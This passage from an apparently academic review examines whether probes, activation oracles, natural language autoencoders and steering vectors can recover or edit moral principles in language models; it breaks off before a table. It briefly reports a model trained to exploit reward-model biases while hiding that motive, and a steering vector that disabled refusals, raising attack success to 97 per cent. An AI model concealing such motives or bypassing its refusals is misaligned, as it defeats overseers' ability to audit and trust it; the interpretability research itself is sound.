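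Three other methods tune a vector to produce the desired answers, regardless of how the model represents the value. On the same model, their correlations were between 0.03 and 0.12, which is not distinguishable from zero, although steering with some of these vectors changed the answers almost as much. A vector can therefore change the answers as intended without having the right relation to other values.

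The correlation held up when Abootorabi and colleagues paraphrased every question and answer, staying at 0.46 for the difference between means. It fell to 0.32 when they favoured examples with a single value label, and to 0.24 in the instruction-tuned version of the model. The correlation was higher in larger models, rising from 0.25 at 0.8 billion parameters to 0.46 at 9 billion. For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper reports both 0.37 and 0.50 for what appears to be the same measurement.

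These results make a random arrangement very unlikely, though not as unlikely as the reported p-values below 10⁻¹³ suggest, because those treat the 190 pairs as independent when they all come from the same 20 vectors. It is less clear whether the arrangement is a circle. If ten neighbouring values all pointed one way along a single line and the other ten pointed the opposite way, there would be no circle, but the rank correlation with the theory would still be about 0.55. Abootorabi and colleagues also plotted the vectors in two dimensions and found that the layout from their best method was close to the theoretical one, which counts against this possibility. A general good-or-bad component, even a large one, could have gone undetected because subtracting the average removes whatever all 20 values share.

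Moral Foundations Theory predicts only a division into two groups. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into communities. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Reblitz-Richardson found this division. In 12 of Yu and colleagues' 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care. In the smaller OLMo model, Reblitz-Richardson found that care paired most often with sanctity, which is in the other group. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, though, so the test could not have reached the usual standard of significance with any data. Abootorabi and colleagues did find that foundations in the same group were more alike, by about 0.10 in cosine for the difference between means. But they used a revised list that divides fairness in two and puts proportionality, the idea that people should get what they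 deserve, in the same group as authority.

### Whether dilemmas combine foundations

Principles often have to settle conflicts between values, so it matters what happens to the directions in those cases. Reblitz-Richardson used 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 possible pairs of foundations. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because the official procedure would mean hours of further pain.

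If the network represented such cases by adding a care direction to an authority direction, then a probe for these dilemmas would have a direction d in the plane that contains the other two. Let e₁ and e₂ be perpendicular vectors of length one in that plane. The share of d that lies in the plane is:

S = (d·e₁)² + (d·e₂)²

A pure combination would have S = 1. At the best layer for each pair, S averaged 0.118, compared with 0.044 for planes formed by two foundations not involved in the dilemma and about 0.001 for random directions. Adding the remaining foundations to the plane hardly increased the share.

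So the dilemma directions are related to the foundations in conflict, but they are far from a simple sum of the two. It is unclear what the other 88 per cent contains. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that it may encode the conflict itself, but also attributes much of it to style, since the dilemmas are very short stories and the other sentences are plain statements.

The two foundations contributed about equally to the part inside the plane. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension between them and not a decision. But the probe was trained only to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, not to predict which foundation should win. One would expect equal contributions from a probe that detects both subjects, whichever way the model would decide. Guarini's contributory standards require knowing how much each consideration counts towards the verdict, which this result doesn't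 show.

### From a value vector to a principle

A direction yields a number for each text. Even a perfect honesty vector would only measure how much honesty is at stake, so people who use it to make decisions have to supply the scope, threshold and exceptions. For example, when Schramowski and colleagues used BERT's moral score to filter the output of another model, GPT-2, they had to set a cut-off for acceptable text, and tried −0.5, 0 and 0.5.

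The constant b in a probe marks the point at which a text counts as being about, say, loyalty, not the point at which loyalty prevails. It also isn't very stable. On the dilemmas, Reblitz-Richardson's probe directions ranked the moral text above its neutral partner in more than 95 per cent of pairs, but with the cut-offs learned from plain statements, the loyalty and authority probes did little better than chance.

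Consider what a network would need for the promise principle, with its threshold of three more people. Suppose that p is 1 if an act would break a promise and 0 if not, and that k and b are again the numbers of people whom keeping and breaking it would help. If the hidden state has a direction for each of these three quantities, one unit in the next feed-forward part could compute:

r = max(0, 3 + k − b − 1000(1 − p))

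A positive r means that the promise must be kept. In Mara's case, r is 3 + 1 − 3 = 1 with three hikers and 0 with four. If there is no promise, the last term subtracts 1,000 and r is 0 for any ordinary head count, so the principle applies only to promises. An exception for coerced promises would need a fourth direction and another large negative term. To raise the threshold from three to five, an engineer would change the first 3 to a 5.

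A real network may spread this calculation over many units or do it in some other way, but it still has to represent both head counts, keep track of which option each belongs to, compare them, and let the result affect the score only when there is a promise. A weighted sum of directions can't do the last step, because the head counts would affect the score by the same amount whether or not there was a promise. None of the three studies from 2026 tested for such a comparison.

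The two rival rules from the thousand training cases need almost the same unit. The rule "at least four people" replaces 3 + k − b with 4 − b, and "at least four times as many" replaces it with 4k − b. When keeping the promise helps exactly one person (k = 1), all three expressions equal 4 − b. To tell the rules apart, a researcher would have to find k and work out how the network combines it with b.

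## How reliably a principle can be decoded

Suppose a researcher finds both head counts in a network's hidden states, with one direction for k and another for b, and trains a probe on a few thousand promises labeled by the rule "at least three more people". The probe will classify new promises almost perfectly, because a linear classifier can learn to output "need not keep" whenever b − k − 2.5 is above zero. A probe trained on labels from either rival rule would do equally well, using b − 3.5 for "at least four people" and b − 4k + 0.5 for "at least four times as many". The researcher could therefore train accurate probes for all three incompatible rules on the same network, even if the network followed none of them.

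### What a successful probe supports

People may take a probe's success to support three different claims. The weakest is that the information is present, meaning that a classifier can sort the cases by their hidden states. A stronger claim is that the model has the concept, so that it represents a broken promise as such, whatever the wording and whether the promise was about a lift or a loan. The strongest is that the model holds the principle and judges promises by it. In the example above, the hidden states contain the head counts, but only the probe compares them.

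Even the claim about information needs a check, because a probe can memorise its training labels. If each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can nearly always fit any set of labels on 4,097 texts. Testing the probe on new texts doesn't always expose this, since they may contain the same words. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for memorisation with control tasks. The researcher gives each word a random label, keeps that label the same in every text, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. For example, "steal" and "thank" might land in one class and "lie" and "help" in the other. Nothing in training would lead a network to encode this division, so a probe that reproduces it in new sentences must have memorised the label of each verb.

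Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe that scores 95 per cent on the real labels, right and wrong, but 90 per cent on the random ones has a selectivity of only five points, and memorised words may explain most of its accuracy.

High selectivity supports only the claim that the network's activations contain information that predicts the labels. If the wrong acts in a data set tend to have longer descriptions, a probe can use length to tell right from wrong. Length won't help it predict the control task's random labels, so the probe will look highly selective although it has found nothing moral.

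### Probes for five ethical frameworks

*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) tests for whole ethical frameworks instead of single values. The researchers used ETHICS, a 2021 benchmark with separate sets of scenarios for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. They turned each scenario into a question with the answers A and B, and gave it to six models from the Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each framework, they trained a linear probe at every layer on the hidden state of the last token.

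In Llama-3.3-70B, decoding accuracy reached about 95 per cent for virtue and 84 per cent for utilitarianism. Accuracy was still 80 to 90 per cent in the smallest model, a version of Gemma without instruction tuning, so pretraining alone makes much of this information available.

Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on the other frameworks, at a layer 65 per cent of the way through the model. The results were very uneven. A deontology probe classified 67 per cent of the virtue items correctly, while a commonsense probe got 51 per cent of the justice items right, which is about chance. They concluded that the models don't reduce ethics to a single good-or-bad dimension, because if they did, every probe should transfer about equally well.

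The wording of the questions undermines this conclusion. The utilitarian prompts describe two scenarios and ask which is preferable, while the virtue prompts ask whether a behaviour reflects a trait. The right answer to a virtue question is yes when a generous gift is paired with "generous", but also when a rude remark is paired with "rude". A probe for good and bad would therefore do poorly on the virtue questions even if the model had only a good-or-bad axis.

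The probes also remained confident when they were wrong. Xu and colleagues measured this by the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a probe's confidence and its accuracy. If a probe is 95 per cent sure of its answers and gets 51 per cent of them right, the error is 0.44, and some of the transfers had errors above 0.4. Relying on whichever probe was most confident gave worse results than averaging all of them. A probe can be confident about unfamiliar text because its confidence, σ(w·h + b), depends only on how far the hidden state h lies from the probe's boundary, and not on whether the text resembles the training set. This overconfidence is a property of the probes, and the model may or may not share it.

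### The conflict score

If a model represents duties and consequences separately, its answers might become unstable when the two disagree. To test this, Xu and colleagues took the probabilities p_d and p_u from the deontological and utilitarian probes and converted each into a confidence, c = 2|p − 0.5|, which is 0 at even odds and 1 at certainty. The conflict score is:

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

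If p_d is 0.95 and p_u is 0.10, the confidences are 0.9 and 0.8, so C = 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. If p_u were 0.45 instead, its confidence would be 0.1 and C would drop to 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.05. Using the smaller confidence keeps C low whenever either probe has low confidence.

Xu and colleagues picked scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of this score and had the model answer each one ten times, with some randomness. They measured instability by the entropy of the answers, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers that were option i. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, a seven-to-three split gives 0.88, and an even split gives 1. The correlation between conflict and entropy was 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B.

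Squaring these correlations shows that conflict accounts for between 8 and 13 per cent of the variation in entropy. Even this is probably too high, since leaving out the middle half of the scenarios tends to inflate a correlation. For Mistral and Llama, only 62 of the 200 scenarios had usable answers. A more serious problem is that a difficult or ambiguous scenario could make both the probes and the answers less stable without the frameworks conflicting, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for difficulty.

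The utilitarian probe's score, p_u, also has no obvious interpretation on a deontological question, which asks whether something should happen given a certain excuse. The probe learned to estimate the probability that scenario A is more pleasant than scenario B, so a gap between p_u and p_d need not be a moral disagreement.

### What survives the later checks

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues reworded the test scenarios without changing their meaning. The probes' predictions for the original and reworded versions correlated only weakly, so the probes had relied partly on the wording of the benchmark's templates. Steering the model along the probe directions changed its preference between A and B but did not improve its ethical accuracy. The probes may have partly detected which letter the model was about to give, which would fit both results.

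Xu and colleagues maintain that the uneven transfer, the way accuracy develops across layers and the overlap between frameworks still hold as descriptive findings. They do, but only as descriptions of how these probes behave on ETHICS. Xu and colleagues also argue that probes relying on surface cues would have transferred uniformly. That would be true of cues common to all five frameworks, but if each framework has its own templates, surface cues will produce the patchy transfer they found. The angles that Reblitz-Richardson measured using matched sentence pairs are still better evidence against a single good-or-bad axis.

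So the study supports the claim that the hidden states of all six models contain enough information to sort the ETHICS items. It doesn't show that a model has the concept of a duty, let alone that it holds a deontological principle, since a concept should still be decodable when the items are reworded.

### Projecting hidden states onto the vocabulary

A probe can detect only what somebody has already labelled. Other methods translate hidden states into words, which could in theory reveal a principle nobody was looking for.

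The simplest of these methods is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes U, the matrix that normally converts the final hidden state into token scores, and applies it to a hidden state h from an earlier layer. The highest entries of Uh show which tokens the model already rates as likely at that layer. Researchers can also apply U to a direction, such as an honesty vector v, in which case the highest entries of Uv might correspond to "honest", "truth" and "sincere".

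A list of tokens like this may identify a topic, but it has no grammar to show how the tokens relate. The tokens "three", "more" and "promise" could come from "keep a promise unless breaking it helps at least three more people" or from its opposite. Because a principle has to be stated in a sentence, researchers have trained language models to write sentences about hidden states.

### Activation oracles

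An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the target model. The question contains a placeholder token. If the oracle's own hidden state at that token is h, and v is the hidden state from the target, the software rescales v to the length of h and adds it:

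h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The oracle then answers in ordinary language. Its training used about a million examples, including questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and predictions of the words before or after a passage.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on fine-tuned copies of the target whose hidden states the oracles had not been trained on. Some copies hinted at a secret word without ever saying it, and the oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. Another copy followed a hidden instruction given in code in its prompt. The oracle identified the instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method. For biographical facts learned in fine-tuning, the oracles for open models got about 14 per cent right and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5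 got 35 per cent. The hidden instruction is the most similar to a principle, but the model had just read it in the prompt. A principle learned in training would be more like the biographical facts, which were much harder to recover than the instruction.

The oracles often guess wrong and give no sign of it. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, repeated the secret-word test with four oracles and asked each how confident it was. The stated numbers were useless, and one oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how many answers agreed worked much better. Accuracy also rose, from 22–43 per cent in free text to 53–65 per cent, when the oracles scored a list of 20 candidate words.

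An oracle could score the three promise rules in the same way. But someone would first have to put the right rule on the list, and as Torrielli and colleagues point out, an auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't know it in advance.

Oracles also have knowledge of their own, and may answer from it instead of from the hidden states they read. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined a common test for oracles, which asks for facts like a country's currency. A Llama model that saw only the input text scored 64 per cent on average, and so did an oracle with access to the hidden states. They then taught a target model facts about imaginary people with made-up countries and foods, and oracles that had not learned these facts scored zero. When the oracle had learned the facts and the target hadn't, the oracle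 scored between 12 and 45 per cent, depending on the attribute. Guessing could explain some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

Karvonen and colleagues later succeeded on a similar test, which suggests that better training helps. But the problem is likely to be worse for morality than for imaginary people, because every language model is trained on a great deal of text about promises. A decoder that describes a model as keeping promises "unless many people would suffer" may be repeating common opinion from its own training data.

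### Natural language autoencoders

Asking an oracle about promises gives it a cue to build an answer around. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic, work without a question. They consist of two language models. The verbaliser turns a hidden state h into a short description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into a hidden state ĥ. Training adjusts both to make ĥ as close to h as possible. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

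FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

E stands for an average over many texts, and h̄ is the average hidden state. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing h̄ every time, and 1 means it is perfect. The two models first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, which brings the FVE to 0.3–0.4. Further training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

Descriptions of a model's hidden states can contain information that the model would not report itself. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Qwen3-8B guess the native language of an essay's author, the age of a blogger and the period of a book. For almost every phrasing of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of its own hidden states than from the text.

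An auditing exercise by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest to recovering a principle. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the automatic graders used in training, and to conceal this motive. Haiku had learned about the graders' supposed biases from documents about an invented Oxford study. The motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor equipped with an autoencoder uncovered the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without seeing the training data. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent of attempts.

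Like a principle, this motive is general and explains behaviour in many different cases. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already encoded the invented study, and it could have been drawing on its own knowledge, like the readers that Li and colleagues tested. The choice of layer also mattered, since a verbaliser for a later layer often mentioned individual habits but never the reward models behind them. To succeed, the auditor only had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases, and did not need to find any threshold or exception. None of these experiments with oracles and autoencoders tried to recover a moral principle.

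### Invented details

The descriptions are often right about the theme of a text and wrong about the details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. Another model, given only the descriptions, could answer classification questions about the original texts with 79 to 86 per cent accuracy. Yet the texts contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93 per cent of the descriptions' individual claims. In one example, from either a released or a retrained Qwen autoencoder, the text gives a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gives three other names.

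These percentages can somewhat understate the method's accuracy, because a correct claim about the model's unspoken reasoning also counts as unsupported if it isn't in the text. Such claims are the ones that matter for finding a principle, but nobody can check them against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens. This helps in discovering that a model suspects a test, but it is less useful for a promise principle, where the reader needs to recover exact details, such as whether the number of people is three or five.

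More training doesn't solve the problem, since it rewards a good reconstruction and not a true description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify a hidden state while explaining it wrongly. Experiments bear this out:

- Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, altered 1,517 specific claims one at a time and found that only about 2 per cent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This is a lower bound, as the test misses some claims that matter.
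- An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes, started one autoencoder from deliberately implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal one, although a judge rated only 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, against 7.6 per cent.

If a description contained the phrase "at least three more people", changing "three" to "five" might therefore leave the score almost untouched.

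Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims in the descriptions by adding a short final phase of training in which a judge rewarded accurate statements and penalised inaccurate ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge could only check claims about the text and its likely continuation, so claims about the model's inner state were neither rewarded nor penalised.

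In a 2026 experiment by Karvonen and others, several methods of reading hidden states, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. This matters because a principle largely consists of such predictions. For example, the promise principle implies what the verdict on Mara would have been with one more hiker.

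Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information of this kind, and the promise unit shows how that could happen. When keeping a promise helps two people and breaking it helps four, the unit computes r = 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. The hidden states contain k = 2, b = 4 and r = 1, but the threshold is in the weights. A network that followed the rule "at least five people" would compute 5 − 4 = 1, so its hidden states would contain the same three numbers. Even a perfectly accurate reader could not tell from that case alone which principle the network follows.

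### What a convincing test would need

A fair test needs a network whose principle is already known. Researchers could fine-tune 30 copies of one model, ten for each of the three rules, on cases about promises where the rules give different verdicts. They would then use new cases to check which rule each copy follows. Two cases are enough to tell the rules apart. Keeping the promise helps two people in both cases, while breaking it helps four people in one and five in the other.

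The decoder must not have been trained on the answer, so it should be built from the original model, as the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues were, and not from a copy that has learned one of the rules. The researchers should also run it on the text alone and on hidden states from the original model. If it outputs the same rule each time, its answer is a guess based on general knowledge.

Where the rules lead to different verdicts, a decoder could also read the coming verdict from the hidden states and infer the rule from that, which anyone could do by asking the model for its verdict. The researchers should therefore give the decoder only cases where the rules agree, and use the cases where they diverge to confirm which rule each copy follows. Cases where keeping the promise helps one person are unsuitable, because all three versions of the promise unit then compute the same number. But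 if keeping helps two people and breaking helps three, the verdict under every rule is to keep the promise, while the units compute 2 for "three more", 1 for "at least four" and 5 for "four times as many". A trained network may not work like this, but in such cases there could at least be a difference for the decoder to find.

Guessing would identify about ten of the 30 copies. If a decoder identified 25, the hidden states would contain information about the rules that the verdicts on those cases do not. If it identified only ten, the rules might still be stored in the weights, which the decoder does not take as input.

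## Whether the model acts on the direction that is decoded

Even if a decoder identified the right rule in 25 of the 30 copies, the verdicts might not depend on the information it used. Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers that both rise with the number of stranded hikers, and the later layers compute the verdict from the first number alone. A probe could always decode the correct head count from the second number, but changing that number would not change any verdict. Real networks can easily hold unused information like this, because whatever an early layer adds to the hidden state can remain there through the last layer even if nothing uses it.

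Two studies suggest that a model's values can be read at layers where editing them doesn't improve its output. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, pushed hidden states towards chosen values and found that doing so in a model's last five layers tended to garble the text. They assume that those layers still carry information about the value but are mainly involved in arranging words. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, a study of workplace values, found that layer 27 of the small model Phi-3.5-mini was the best place to read the values, but pushing the hidden states improved the model's answers at layer 16 and not at layer 27.

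Researchers test whether the model acts on a direction by changing the hidden state along it and checking whether the output changes. This method, called steering, adds a vector while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. If the output changes as predicted, the later layers respond to the direction. But they may not rely on it in ordinary use, because a large change can create hidden states that no text would produce.

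### The smallest sufficient step

If v is a vector of length one, steering replaces the hidden state h with:

h′ = h + εv

The number ε sets how far to push. Many researchers find it by trial and error, but Jin and colleagues calculate it from a probe. The probe gives the probability that a text expresses the value as σ(w·h + b), and v is the probe's own direction, w/‖w‖. Since w·v = ‖w‖, a step of ε raises the probe's score by ε‖w‖. To reach a chosen probability P₀, the score has to equal the corresponding log-odds:

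w·h + ε‖w‖ + b = ln(P₀/(1 − P₀))

Solving for ε gives:

ε = [ln(P₀/(1 − P₀)) − w·h − b] / ‖w‖

If w = (3, 4), b = −2 and h = (0, 0), then w has length 5 and v = (0.6, 0.8). The initial score is −2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.12. Raising the probability to 0.5, where the log-odds are zero, takes a step of (0 − 0 + 2)/5 = 0.4 along v. This moves the hidden state to (0.24, 0.32), where the score is 0.72 + 1.28 − 2 = 0. Reaching a probability of 0.9 takes a step of 0.84, about twice as long.

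No shorter change would be enough, because a change δ raises the score by w·δ, which is largest for a given length when δ points along w. For example, changing only the first number would take a step of 0.67 to reach a probability of 0.5. If the probability is already above P₀, Jin and colleagues leave the hidden state unchanged.

The formula guarantees only the probe's output. If the later layers do not use the direction, the probe's probability will rise to 0.9 but the model's verdict will stay the same.

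### What a fixed step can do to a rule

Steering could in theory change a principle. In the promise unit, r = max(0, 3 + k − b − 1000(1 − p)), where b is again the number of people whom breaking the promise would help. Subtracting 2 along the direction for b makes the unit compute 3 + k − (b − 2), or 5 + k − b, which raises the threshold from three to five. The model doesn't use this unit to judge theft, so its verdicts on theft would not change.

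But the step works by making the network treat four hikers as two. Any other part of the network that reads the same direction also gets the wrong number, so the model might say two if a user asked how many hikers were stranded. No fixed step can turn "at least three more" into "at least four", because the unit would have to stop using k. If an engineer instead pushed along a direction for "this must be done" after the unit had finished, the push would apply whether or not there was a promise.

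To show that an edit has changed a principle, researchers would need to test cases on both sides of a threshold and cases outside the principle's scope. Experiments so far have mostly measured how often answers favour a value or name a framework.

### Controlled value vector activation

Jin and colleagues tested their method on Schwartz's ten basic values. They first asked GPT-4o for sentences that expressed a value and, separately, for sentences that opposed it. These were poor training data because the positive sentences for security were often about digital or financial security, and the two sets shared only three of their 25 most frequent words. They then had GPT-4o write an opposing version of each positive sentence, keeping the scenario the same and the grammar as similar as possible. The number of shared words rose to 17, and 100 of these pairs per value were enough to train the probes.

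Projecting the achievement vector onto the vocabulary of Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave "perseverance" and "persistence", and projecting the hedonism vector gave "indulge" and "treats". The power vector gave "politician", but also "however" and "ApiController", a programming term. These vectors came from layer 31 of a 32-layer model, and the method doesn't steer the last five layers, so the words don't describe the vectors used for steering.

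The method steers every token, at each earlier layer where the probe is more than about 90 per cent accurate. A gate turns it off for questions that have nothing to do with the value. The gate is a separate classifier that reads the question. Without it, Llama-2-7B's score on four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 47.6 to 27.2 per cent, when guessing would give 25. With the gate, the score was 45.5 per cent. So the gate supplies a kind of scope, but from outside the network, and it selects topics where a principle's scope would select kinds of act. (One of the four subjects that Jin and colleagues counted as unrelated to any of the ten values was business ethics.)

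The test of control used questions that set a value against something else, such as whether Sarah should spend her bonus on a luxurious holiday or save it for her child's education. Three people judged 100 of Llama-2's answers and found that 79 to 87 per cent favoured the intended value, compared with 30 to 43 per cent when a prompt told the model to hold that value and 47 to 52 per cent with an ordinary difference-of-means vector. Nearly all the steered answers were fluent. According to automatic scoring, the method worked about as well when the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the value.

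Steering changed the choices the model recommended here, as well as its tone. But a model that recommended pleasure in every case, however much it harmed Sarah's child, would get a perfect score for hedonism. When asked about celebrating traditional holidays at the expense of more personal celebrations, the unsteered model began listing pros and cons. The steered model praised tradition as a source of joy and didn't mention the conflict. The method makes the model favor a value more often, but nothing in the results suggests a rule for when it should.

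### Values with and without a prompt

A prompt can make a model express almost any value, so a value vector might reflect the instruction and not the model. To compare these possibilities, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, collected 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots. They had each model answer the questions once without a system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede a conversation) and once with one that told it to prioritise a value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The difference in average hidden states gave an "intrinsic" vector for the unprompted answers and a "prompted" vector for the prompted ones.

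The two vectors for the same value point partly in the same direction. To test what remains without the overlap, Han and colleagues subtracted from each vector v₁ its projection onto the other, v₂:

v₁ − (v₁·v₂ / v₂·v₂) v₂

They then steered Qwen2.5-7B with all four versions and gave it Schwartz's questionnaire, first with six fixed answers to choose from and then with free-form answers that GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10. These are the average increases in the score for the intended value, over ten values and five languages:

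| Vector | Fixed answers | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic, overlap removed | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted, overlap removed | 1.62 | 0.52 |

After removing the overlap between the prompted and intrinsic vectors, the prompted vector keeps most of its effect on fixed answers, but the intrinsic vector loses most of its effect. On free-form answers, what remains of each vector has about the same weak effect.

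Compared with the intrinsic vectors, the prompted vectors also make the model more obedient. Han and colleagues subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one for each of the ten values, which include tradition and benevolence, and found that the differences were similar to one another, with an average cosine of 0.48. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B along the average difference while giving it harmful requests and a system prompt that encouraged it to comply. This largely disabled the model's refusals, raising the attack success rate on one benchmark from 13 per cent with the system prompt alone to 97 per cent.

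There is better evidence that the shared part represents the values themselves. Its ten directions matched Schwartz's four broad groups of values fairly well, while the directions for the difference between the vectors did not. The intrinsic vectors also produced more varied wording. When Han and colleagues steered towards achievement, the frequent words were "work", "project" and "high" with the intrinsic vector, but "achievement", "growth" and "goals" with the prompted one. Part of the effect of prompted steering is therefore to make value words more frequent. Steering also changed behaviour, at least in a benchmark based on text-adventure games, where steering towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering towards benevolence reduced both.

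"Intrinsic" means only that the model expressed the value without being instructed to in a system prompt, not that it has values of its own. The models have an intrinsic vector for all ten values, including power and universalism, which conflict in Schwartz's theory, so having the vector can't be the same as holding the value. Han and colleagues also didn't pair answers that expressed a value with answers to the same questions that didn't, so an intrinsic vector may partly measure whether a question tends to elicit the value. This would fit their finding that units specific to intrinsic achievement respond to mentions of personal projects and setbacks, even when the text doesn't mention achievement.

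The study shows that training gives a model ways to express values without being instructed to. Calling one of these values the model's own would take further evidence, such as the model consistently prioritizing it over other values in many cases. The steering experiments change such priorities but don't establish what they were before steering.

### Gating one ethical framework

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, tried to control whether a model reasons as a deontologist or a utilitarian. They assumed that some attention heads supply information to both kinds of reasoning, which then separate in the feed-forward part of the same layer. They looked for these branch points as follows:

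1. They trained a probe on the output of every attention head, using the deontology and utilitarianism questions from ETHICS, and kept the heads that predicted both sets of answers well.
2. In each layer, they selected feed-forward units whose input weights aligned with the output vector for the word "deontology", and others that aligned with "utilitarianism".
3. They counted a layer as a branch point if it had at least one shared head and the two sets of units differed.

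To favour utilitarianism, the intervention recomputed the units found only in the deontology set as if the shared heads had contributed nothing, while all other units still received the full signal. This affected only about a fifth of the units in a layer. A layer counted as a branch point if the two sets of units differed at all, and 25 of the 32 layers in Llama-2-7B met this criterion.

The models judged everyday dilemmas from Reddit. Blocking the deontology units in Llama-2 raised the share of its judgments that were utilitarian from 62 to 84 per cent, and blocking the utilitarian units lowered it to 20 per cent. Yi-1.5 behaved similarly. In Vicuna, blocking the utilitarian units lowered the share from 81 to 15 per cent, as expected, but blocking the deontology units also lowered it, to 61 per cent, when it should have risen.

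For finer control, Yuan and colleagues recorded hidden states while each framework was blocked and extracted a utilitarian direction u and a deontological direction d. Let a = d − u, and let α_U and α_D be the desired shares of the two frameworks. The update is:

h′ = h + [ln(α_D/α_U) − a·h] a/‖a‖²

This is the smallest-step formula with a in place of w and no constant, except that it sets the probability exactly instead of only raising it to a minimum. In Llama-2, the average share was within five percentage points of the target at all eleven settings from 0 to 100 per cent, but in Yi-1.5 it was off by up to 20 points.

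These shares measure which framework the model names. The model is prompted to give a verdict, "Morally Acceptable" or "Morally Unacceptable", and then a sentence that begins "From a" and names one of the two frameworks. The score compares the probabilities of "utilitarianism" and "deontology" where the framework is named, after the model has written its verdict. Yuan and colleagues also chose the feed-forward units by their alignment with these two words, so the method could succeed by changing which framework the model names without changing much else.

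Two checks tested more than which framework the model named. In the first, human readers found that the rest of the sentence matched the named framework in 81 per cent of Llama-2's answers and 85 per cent of Vicuna's. But a model that has just written "utilitarianism" will tend to write about consequences anyway. In the second, Llama-2 had to choose between never violating individual rights and maximising overall welfare, with no framework named. When the target was 70 per cent utilitarian, it chose welfare 73 per cent of the time, and it came within ten points of the other targets. This is the best evidence in these studies that steering can change which principle a model endorses, although the model was choosing between general statements rather than judging a particular case.

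### Isolating one value from the others

Adjusting one value should leave the others unchanged. Mittal and colleagues tested this with 21 workplace values, such as privacy, competence and innovation, and scenarios that usually involve several of them. They first contrasted answers that followed all of a scenario's values with answers that violated them all. The resulting vectors for different values were nearly identical, with average cosine similarities between 0.91 and 0.94, and mostly captured compliance in general.

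Even that direction had little effect in some models. As a check, Mittal and colleagues subtracted vectors of this kind instead of adding them, which should make answers less compliant. At the highest strength, this reduced compliance in Mistral-7B from 87 to 63 per cent. Compliance barely changed in Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, although each model's vectors came from its own compliant and non-compliant answers.

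The proposed alternative uses two prompts. One lists all the values that matter in a scenario, and the other leaves out the target value. A pair of answers passed only if a judge model found that the first followed the target value, the second didn't, and both followed at least half of the other values. Of about 2,965 candidate pairs per model, between 384 and 803 passed. The average absolute cosine between vectors fell to about 0.1 in Qwen and Mistral and to 0.45 in Phi.

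Separating the vectors did not make the values separately controllable. Mittal and colleagues divided the average change in the target value by the average size of the changes in the other values. Changing one value separately would require a ratio well above 1. The ratio was −0.53 for Qwen and −0.14 for Mistral, so steering towards a value made their answers less compliant with it on average. For Phi it was 0.45, which means the other values changed about twice as much as the target did.

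Combining the vectors into one and adding it in every scenario worked better. The table shows the percentage of 800 test scenarios in which the judge found that the answer followed every relevant value:

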